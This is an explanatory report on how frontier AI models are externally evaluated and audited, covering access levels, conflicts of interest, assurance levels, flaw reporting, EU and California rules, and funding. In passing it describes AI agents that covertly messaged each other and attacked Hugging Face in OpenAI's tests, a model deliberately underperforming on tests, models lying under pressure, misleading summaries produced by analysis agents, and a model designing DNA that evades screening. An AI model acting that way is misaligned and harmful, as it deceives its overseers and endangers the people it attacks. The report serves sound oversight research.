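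The model versions an evaluator receives can matter as much as the time allowed for testing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI turned off its biological content filters and supplied a "railfree" version that had not learned to refuse. One task in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The version meant for release refused outright, while the railfree version usually succeeded against one commercial screening program, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. An evaluator with only the release version would have learned that it refused, but not what would happen if someone got around the refusals.

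SecureBio tested the safeguards separately after OpenAI released Sol to a limited group. Sol answered 99% of safe biological questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. Evaluators given only the model without safeguards could not find this weakness, so they need both versions.

Evaluators also need the final version, which may not exist until just before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how this affected testing of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattack assistance. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem, and that outside red-teamers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards). But AISI could not properly test that version. Its evaluation therefore applied to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and the public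 had to rely on OpenAI's account of the final ones.

### Tests by rivals and by resident evaluators

Another developer already has many of the skills and computers that a small non-profit lacks. In their 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's models. Tests designed by another company are useful because a developer may have overlooked the same problem for years. But the models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect the decision to release them. Each company also had a commercial reason to find fault with its rival, and a reason to be polite, because the rival was testing its models at the same time. Such a cross-check is probably better at finding specific faults than at settling whether either company's models are safe enough.

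In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR describes this as the field's first embedded evaluation partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is interested in one too.

Embedded evaluators could avoid several of the problems described above. If they work at the company all year, they don't have to fit their work into the week before a release. They could examine models the company uses only internally, and might notice agents leaving one another messages before those agents attacked anyone. How much they achieve will depend on what they are allowed to look at and whether they can tell anyone outside the company about it.

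Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic and promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. An alarming report from its evaluators could make it harder for their colleagues to sell Claude. NPR found that neither company acknowledged this possible conflict in its press release. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

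Accenture's conflict of interest does not prove that its evaluators will be lenient with Anthropic, and non-profits have conflicts too. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. A large consulting firm might find it easier to drop a client than would a small evaluator whose work depends on access to a few companies' models. But METR disclosed its conflict in a report that readers can judge, while Accenture has yet to explain publicly how it will handle its own.

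### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests to a model and read its answers, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's internal workings. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations, which can contain information that does not appear in the answer. An evaluator who has the model's weights can also retrain or alter it, which Angell and colleagues' method for measuring rare failures requires. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probability the model gave to each word.

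The cases above are hard to place on this scale. SecureBio could query a model with its refusals removed, which no customer can do, but this was still black-box access. METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face attack, but it could read the agents' unedited reasoning and interview nine OpenAI researchers. The transcripts were probably more useful for what METR wanted to know than the weights would have been.

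Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure the value of different kinds of access. They compared access with data (how many queries the auditor can make) and computing power. If one of these can replace another, a company that refuses to show a model's internals could offer more queries instead.

Their "auditor" is a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied its access, its number of queries, and its size, which represents computing power. They trained it repeatedly with each combination and measured how well it did. Combinations that produce equally good audits show how much of one resource can make up for a lack of another.

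### Three audits with different needs

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that each turn five numbers into a yes-or-no prediction, and had the probe estimate the gap using 4 to 100 queries. Depending on the other resources, a larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With the larger probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10.

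This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If an auditor simply compares 50 predictions from each group, the standard error can reach 10 percentage points, so more queries help considerably. Access to the model's internals adds little, because the auditor can estimate the gap from the outputs alone.

Another task was to catch a dishonest developer, such as one who is asked for a model's decision on a particular loan applicant and sends back its decision on somebody else. Goyal and colleagues created this kind of substitution for 1,500 small classifiers. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

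A probe given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Its average score rose by 0.08 when it was also given the raw number behind each answer, by another 0.06 with the last internal layer, and by another 0.05 with the layer closest to the input. These gains brought the average to about 0.69, which is still weak detection. But no amount of data or computing power could replace this access, because a "yes" alone contains no information about which applicant it belongs to.

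The remaining task used real language models, four open-weight ones with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to decide whether a reply was a lie. For training, Goyal and colleagues used conversations in which hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The average scores, on the same scale, were:

| What the probe could see | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
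|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many conversations almost made up for the missing layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a company might give an auditor most of the benefit by revealing only the layer closest to the output. But an access rule that suited one model could be wrong for another. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, where deeper layers continued to help.

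### What the experiments say about open-ended use

The lie-detection probe did much worse on kinds of lie it had not seen in training. With the most data and access, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. It did no better than guessing when a model under pressure from a harmful request chose a different answer from the one it would normally give, scoring 0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model. More training data often made results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and for lies told under pressure, so did more access. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie.

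That result is troubling for tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that deliberately chose wrong answers on a test of hacking or biological knowledge would be doing something quite similar to the case in which the probe failed. OpenAI has already found that reading Astra's reasoning does not reliably catch deliberate underperformance. White-box access might still offer a reliable way to catch it, but not with a detector trained only on lies that models were told to tell.

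Even with the 0.98 score, the detector would be hard to use on real conversations. A detector with that score could catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, it would flag 930 lies and about 70,000 honest replies in every million replies. An auditor could use it to choose conversations for closer reading, but not to decide whether a particular reply was a lie.

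The small classifiers are even less like a chatbot. Each takes five numbers, and the researchers knew the exact mix of inputs they were sampling from. This resembles the spam filter, for which a random sample of outputs is enough. The probe also needed examples labeled with the right answers, which auditors don't have for kinds of harm they haven't discovered yet. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks can't represent all audits. Their charts also use the best of 64 training runs, as measured on the test data, and a real auditor couldn't tell which run was best.

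Their more general point, that the right access depends on the question, does seem to carry over. An auditor who wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful advice mainly needs a representative sample of conversations and competent graders, and the model's activations would add little. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is hiding an ability, or whether the developer is supplying genuine results, needs to see more than the model's answers. None of the experiments covers the search for unknown failures, where an expert's time may be scarcer than any of the three resources.

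### The case for deep access and the case against

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, and that these are not enough. Public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, whether its results apply more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The paper calls for auditors to have secure access to model internals, training processes, company records and staff, in proportion to what each audit is meant to establish. It also calls for audits to cover models that companies use only internally, where the Hugging Face attack began.

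Some experimental evidence supports this. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary outside access did not. But they also cite a comparison in which lie detectors with internal access did only slightly better than detectors without it.

Companies worry about losing trade secrets and exposing private information. These concerns are serious. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary access to infer a model's hidden characteristics, extract its training data, copy its abilities into another model and find jailbreaks. A thief who stole the weights from an auditor could run the model without any safeguards. If the model can attack well-protected systems, the audit itself could create a serious risk.

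The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add expertise and independence. It recommends them "where appropriate" to supplement the companies' internal assessments. Brundage and colleagues see no reason to trust companies that check their own work, given how self-checking has turned out in other industries. The two sides therefore disagree more about who decides when outside assessments are needed than about whether they can help.

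Security concerns are a better argument for controlling auditors' access than for refusing it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and to specialists who test their computer security. They suggest letting a few members of an audit team inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's investigation worked much like this, as its investigators read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues also propose having AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive to share. METR's experience is a reason for caution, because its analysis agents produced misleading summaries. The investigators could check these against the originals, but an auditor who saw only the summaries would have had little chance of noticing that they were misleading.

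### Who decides what the public sees

Even with good access, an evaluator may be unable to publish what it finds. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually share non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Goyal and colleagues cite an October 2026 Reuters report on a fight over what independent reviews make public.

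SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so they can point out confidential business information. It also withholds biological details that could help someone cause harm. But it doesn't let developers remove results because they are unfavourable, and it says whether any redactions affect its conclusions. It publishes its own reports or statements alongside the developer's, so readers don't have to rely on what the developer chooses to report.

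OpenAI had more control over the Hugging Face report, because it could remove any non-public information. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Readers therefore can't check how METR interpreted many passages, and the agents often wrote in a private shorthand that even the investigators found hard to follow.

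METR dealt with this by negotiating a front-page statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Without it, readers could not tell a nearly complete report from a heavily cut one. However, the statement covers only what the investigators saw, and OpenAI helped choose the questions and supplied all the data.

METR also disclosed that, while writing, the investigators were aware that a report which made trouble for OpenAI might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this affected some of their judgments during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Even with strict rules about redaction, a developer can influence a report in this way as long as investigators need its permission to come back.

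## Who has to coordinate, and how the work can be divided

The risk of a general-purpose AI model depends on facts known to different groups. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found. The deployer knows who uses the product and for what. Doctors and security specialists know which mistakes lead to injury or damage, and governments may know which attackers are active and how they work. An evaluator with full access to the model can still know nothing about a clinic that uses it. These groups therefore have to share some of what they know, though each has reasons to keep it private.

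### Two products built on one model

Suppose a developer sells access to a model. A clinic uses it to build a chatbot that answers patients' questions between appointments. A security company uses it to build a tool that, with customers' permission, tries to break into their networks to find weaknesses.

The developer can test the model on thousands of invented medical conversations and measure, for instance, how often it agrees with someone who wants to stop taking their heart tablets. The developer can't know that many of the clinic's patients are over 70 and write in Bengali. The clinic can test the chatbot, including the instructions and treatment guidelines it has added, on its own patients' questions and have its doctors mark the answers. It can also find out what happened to a patient afterwards, which the developer can rarely do.

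The developer has to tell the clinic which languages and kinds of conversation it tested, where the model did badly and when the model is about to change. Even a change that makes the model's tone warmer can lead to more errors, and a clinic that didn't know about it would keep trusting its old evaluation results. The clinic has to report dangerous answers to the developer, with patients' details removed.

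One clinic may still see too few cases to notice a problem. If the chatbot causes a serious injury once in 50,000 conversations, a clinic with 20,000 conversations a year has a 67% chance of seeing none that year. A hundred such clinics would together expect about 40 injuries a year, and a health regulator that collected their reports could spot the pattern.

With the security tool, the developer can measure how far the model gets through an attack with its safeguards off and look for suspicious patterns across accounts. The security company knows its customers and can check that each one owns the network it wants tested. Whether a series of commands is a crime or a service depends on that ownership, which can't be determined from the commands. Security specialists can judge whether an exploit would save an attacker time. A government agency might know that a hostile group has started using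 a particular technique.

This information is harder to share than the clinic's because a list of a customer's unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to a thief, and the agency may not want to reveal how it learned about the group. The agency could instead give the developer a test task based on the technique and keep the intelligence behind it secret.

When a security tool and a clinic's product use the same model, a change that suits one may harm the other. Stricter refusals might stop some attackers but also stop the security tool partway through a job, with little effect on the clinic. A warmer tone might matter to the clinic but have little effect on the security tool. A single verdict on the model would therefore be of limited use to either deployer.

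### Splitting the duties

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, propose a division of duties between providers and deployers for one kind of harm, unfair treatment of social groups. Providers make a model available to others and may or may not have trained it. Because what counts as fair depends on the context, and a general-purpose model has no single context, they set out what each side should investigate and disclose rather than prescribing outcomes.

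Providers should study how their training decisions affect the model's later behaviour. If they can't afford the research, they should disclose enough for outsiders to do it. They should also disclose which deployers they supply and in what fields, because otherwise the provider and the deployer can each blame the other when a product treats people badly. This would also show where many products share one model. In those cases, a person might meet the same bias when applying for a job, a school and a flat.

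Deployers should disclose what they use the model for, how they personalise its answers and which social groups their users belong to. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data on social groups can endanger some people, such as non-citizens, and suggest that deployers might share it only with auditors and public agencies.

They also classify evaluations by when they happen, whether the data come from real life, and who does the work:

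| Stage and data | Inside the organisation | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, invented data | Benchmarks | Bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) |
| Before release, real data | Historical data | Compliance audits |
| After release, invented data | Simulations | Public red-teaming |
| After release, real data | A/B tests (comparing two versions on users) | Incident reports |

The categories are rough, since a bug bounty can also run after release, but a developer can use the table to see what it has left out. A developer that uses only benchmarks covers one of the eight boxes. OpenAI's deployment simulation belongs with historical data and covers none of the right-hand column.

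The proposal seems to carry over well to harmful advice, which also depends on who receives it. It works less well for cyberattack assistance, because attackers don't disclose their use. Someone using a stolen account or a downloaded open-weight model won't appear on any provider's list of customers. Publishing the list could also show attackers which hospitals rely on a model with a known flaw. A confidential register held by a regulator would avoid most of that risk.

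### Faults between components

Dividing the work by organisation can mean that nobody checks how the parts behave together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, and a company database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's software analyses the combined text and reports a mental-health crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the employer receives a formal report about an employee who was only briefly stressed.

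Each component could have passed its own test. Suppose employees send 10,000 messages, 50 of which describe a real crisis, and the crisis detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It will catch about 48 of the crises and raise about 498 false alarms, so more than 90% of the formal reports will be mistaken. Yet the detector's maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, and the language model's reply might be suitable for a real crisis. The late-night messages could cause even more false alarms if the maker tested the detector only on single messages.

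Neumann and Singh argue that audits of models miss such problems because they examine the model apart from its uses. Audits of finished applications may detect the bad result but often can't establish which component or combination of components caused it. Usually no organisation can see every component. An open-weight model solves only part of this problem, because the surrounding software may still be closed to inspection.

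They recommend research on ways to trace data from one component to the next and to test a system in different configurations. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such faults occur. Testing every configuration is usually impossible, since six components with three settings each can be combined in 729 ways. But the employer uses only one configuration at a time, and could test it before launch and again whenever a supplier changes something, if suppliers announce their changes. Agents make this harder because they can choose their tools while they work, so there may be no fixed configuration to test.

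The deployer is usually best placed to run these tests because it put the components together. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly recommends that responsibility follow an organisation's actual control over models, permissions and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. If a small clinic controls the set-up but lacks the skill to test it, its supplier could run the tests and the clinic's doctors could judge the answers. Raman and colleagues note that a deployer that substantially modifies a model can also take on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act.

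### Four levels of assurance

A clinic that can't inspect the developer's work needs to know how much to trust an outside audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident auditors can be in their conclusions and what they could still have missed. The cost estimates also come from Brundage and colleagues, who describe them as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
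|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, some internal documents | Abilities that take great skill to elicit; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, test records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million a year |
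| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

At level 1, auditors trust most of what the company tells them. They might conclude that in three weeks of testing "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AISI could not do this for GPT-5.5's final safeguards. At level 3, auditors watch major training runs and releases as they happen. Level 4 is meant for cases where auditors must assume that the company, or a country, is trying to cheat, such as under an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

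Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced general-purpose AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. SecureBio's four business days with Astra were short even by level 1 standards.

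An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or go back for review when those conditions change. The clinic could then see that a certificate issued for last month's version no longer applied.

But the levels mostly measure how far auditors can trust what a company tells and shows them, not how much of the model's use the tests cover. A level 4 audit might prove that a developer ran all the medical tests it claimed to, even if none was in Bengali. A deployer would need to know both the audit's level and which uses the tests covered.

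### Reporting flaws and protecting testers

Users and independent researchers will find flaws that even the best-organised tests miss, and it is often unclear whom they should tell. At an October 2024 workshop, according to the blog Freedom to Tinker, the Google DeepMind researcher Nicholas Carlini said that testers of ordinary software have rules about whom to inform and when, whereas with AI he typically writes a paper and posts it online. He also pointed out that a flaw in a model offered through an API affects every deployer that uses it as well as the developer.

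If a patient tells a clinic that a certain way of asking its chatbot gets dangerous advice about doses, the clinic could fix its own instructions, but the same question might still work at other clinics and on other developers' models. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call for shared arrangements to handle such flaws, on behalf of 34 researchers in machine learning, law, security and other fields. The group's paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025), proposes that developers run programmes for reporting a broad range of flaws, and that a common system pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect. In a talk of the same name, Longpre argued that developers' internal teams, however good, struggle to cover the enormous range of possible flaws.

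Distributing a report widely is risky if it shows how to defeat a safeguard, because readers could use it to do so. The full report could go to the affected developers first, and deployers might receive only a description of the problem until there was a fix. That description would be enough for a clinic to suspend its chatbot's advice on doses. This works less well for open-weight models, since the people who downloaded them may never install the fix.

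Testers also need legal protection. A developer's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so a researcher who tries can lose their account or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or from the company, that this won't happen to someone who tests in good faith. Giving researchers special accounts is not always enough because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, special treatment would spoil a test of safeguards that operate across a whole service. For example, a tester has to look like an ordinary customer to learn whether a developer notices an attack split among several accounts.

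An attacker who is caught could claim to be a researcher, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established good practice. Testers could also leave a sealed plan with a third party beforehand, which would make it harder for an attacker to invent an excuse later. Professional auditors may turn down work on the most dangerous systems, which most need an independent check, if a lawsuit could cost them far more than their fee.

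### What experts favour

Many experts support these measures. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Agreement varied by risk, so each measure has a range:

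| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside check of the company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering of requests and answers | 51–84% |

The differences between the top few measures are too small to support a ranking. The panel also had few members from industry (six people, or 7.9%), while 40.8% worked in academia and 39.5% in non-profits. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance.

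The researchers also asked the experts to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would supervise it. At least 97% considered each of these six measures technically feasible. The survey is therefore good evidence that these experts want outside audits done properly. It is much weaker evidence about four-day audits done at a developer's invitation. It also records the experts' opinions, not measurements of harm prevented.

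### Governments testing together

Governments can share some of the work. In 2024, several set up an informal network of AI safety institutes, since renamed the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Brundage and colleagues list its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2025, all of these except the United States appeared in the announcement of a joint test of AI agents.

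A network of institutes can evaluate models in more languages, since no single institute will have staff who can judge medical advice in Swahili, Korean and French. Its members can also compare their results to check the tests themselves.

For example, suppose two institutes test the same agent on the same 500 tasks, each in its own language, and the agent fails 12% of the time at one and 18% at the other. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The agent may be less safe in the second language, but the second institute may also have translated the tasks differently, allowed more attempts or used a stricter grader. The institutes could exchange records and grade each other's results. If the gap disappeared, the grading caused it; otherwise, they could run both versions on the same software. Without these checks, a government might blame the model for a difference in how the two institutes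 ran the test.

Brundage and colleagues write that public reports on government tests are still uncommon, with AISI an exception. They also know of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. China and the United States both restrict moving data across borders, which makes it harder for foreign auditors to help.

Reporting after release is patchy too. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to govern advanced AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Clinics in one country may therefore not learn of a flaw that has injured patients in another, even if they use the same model.

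### Whether the law requires outside evaluation

The EU's Code of Practice is one way of complying with a law, the AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* is therefore right to describe outside evaluation as a requirement, and the independent experts who led the drafting are also right to call the Code "voluntary" in a statement published in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

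The Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter, however, commits to using qualified independent evaluators. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's activations, its reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

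Developers that don't sign the Code can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Brundage and colleagues name Meta and Chinese companies among those that had not signed by January 2026. The same overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission can start enforcing the rules, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall. The Decoder reported that the Code's first draft named the EU's AI Office as a possible tester alongside outside evaluators, which might have given governments a larger part in testing.

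The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator could matter a great deal. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff between them, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. If many developers prepare releases in the same month, some could truthfully report that no suitable evaluator was available.

The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also defines independence. An evaluator must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and must be free of the developer's control when reaching conclusions. This would probably rule out a small firm that earned most of its income from one developer. The definition is less clear about a large consulting firm that also promotes the developer's products, which may have a conflict of interest without depending on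 the developer.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents vary with the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the causes, including the requests and answers involved and any safeguard that failed.

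These deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. If a patient dies after following the chatbot's advice, the clinic will usually know first, and the developer may not know at all. The Code therefore requires developers to tell deployers and users how to report incidents, and to look for incidents themselves in police reports, news, social media and research. The ten-day deadline's practical effect will depend on how promptly clinics report. They may hesitate if they fear a lawsuit or can't tell whether the chatbot was to blame.

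California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is weaker on outside evaluation. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, so it normally wouldn't cover a single patient's death after bad advice. The European deadlines fit the clinic's case better, though they too depend on someone telling the developer about the incident.

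### Who should pay

Evaluators currently get most of their money from philanthropy and the companies they assess. Payment by the company is simple and could expand quickly because developers have the money, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

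Accountants limit this danger by avoiding dependence on any one client, often with a threshold of 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If all its clients paid the same amount, an evaluator would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many developers of the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold might have to be higher for AI, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work.

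Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues' estimates suggest that $10 million would pay for 16 to 33 audits at level 1, or at most ten at level 2.

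A fund would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but a developer could still refuse access to an evaluator it disliked. METR took no fee from OpenAI, yet its investigators worried about discouraging future invitations. The fund would therefore work much better if evaluators also had a right of access that a developer could not withdraw after an unfavourable report.

Insurers could pay for audits instead of the audited company. They have an interest in accurate assessments because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer normally relies on its customers having accidents at different times, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect thousands of clinics at once. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge this difficulty and say that insurance would need clear liability laws to work. Brundage and colleagues also mention levies and payments by deployers in high-stakes industries.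 They don't recommend a particular scheme because there is little evidence on how well any of the alternatives work, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from companies paying for their own audits.

### One central body or many evaluators

Several small evaluators are likely to find more flaws than one large evaluator. If a team has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, three teams working independently have a 94% chance of finding it between them. The advantage shrinks if they all use the same automated tools and instructions. Small organisations can also specialise, as SecureBio does in biology, and if one overlooks a type of flaw, another may still catch it.

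Spreading tests among many organisations adds risk when testing itself is dangerous. If each organisation that holds an unprotected model has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1% with one organisation and 18% with 20. Government bodies may also be the only ones that can use secret information about attackers. It makes sense to leave the most dangerous cybersecurity tests to a few secure organisations, and to spread tests of harmful advice among many, including doctors, patients' groups and speakers of less common languages.

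A central body could still set standards for all AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. It would accredit AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those whose work is poor. They warn that rigid standards could turn audits into box-ticking, and that either the industry or a single government might capture the body. They suggest varying its funding, appointing board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and giving several governments a say. When several specialists work on one audit, a lead auditor should take responsibility for the whole, so that nobody assumes someone else checked the difficult part.

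### Limiting who can use a capability

Developers can reduce how much testing they need by restricting who uses a model's most dangerous abilities. Uuk and colleagues asked their panel about measures including identity checks on customers, staged release and limits on risky functions. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking features after classifying the model as Critical in cybersecurity.

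Suppose 10,000 people apply to use such a feature and 100 of them are attackers. If the developer's checks admit 95% of honest applicants and 5% of attackers, the feature will have 9,405 honest users and five attackers. The share of attackers falls from one in 100 to about one in 1,900. The developer also knows who the users are and what work they do, so it can test the feature on a sample of that work and investigate anything unusual. This makes the problem a little more like the spam filter problem.

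The checks also turn away 495 honest applicants. These may well be small companies, students and volunteers who have trouble proving who they are but still have networks to defend. Five attackers can do serious damage, especially with a tool that works at scale, and others may steal an approved user's password. Such restrictions also lose much of their value once an open-weight model can do the same things. They do nothing about risks that arise inside the developer. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, with no customer involved.

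For harmful advice, the nearest equivalent is to restrict what the chatbot will discuss instead of who can use it, as a bank does when its assistant answers only questions about fees. But if the clinic limited its chatbot to appointments and repeat prescriptions, some patients would take their other questions to a public chatbot, and the clinic could not see or correct the answers.
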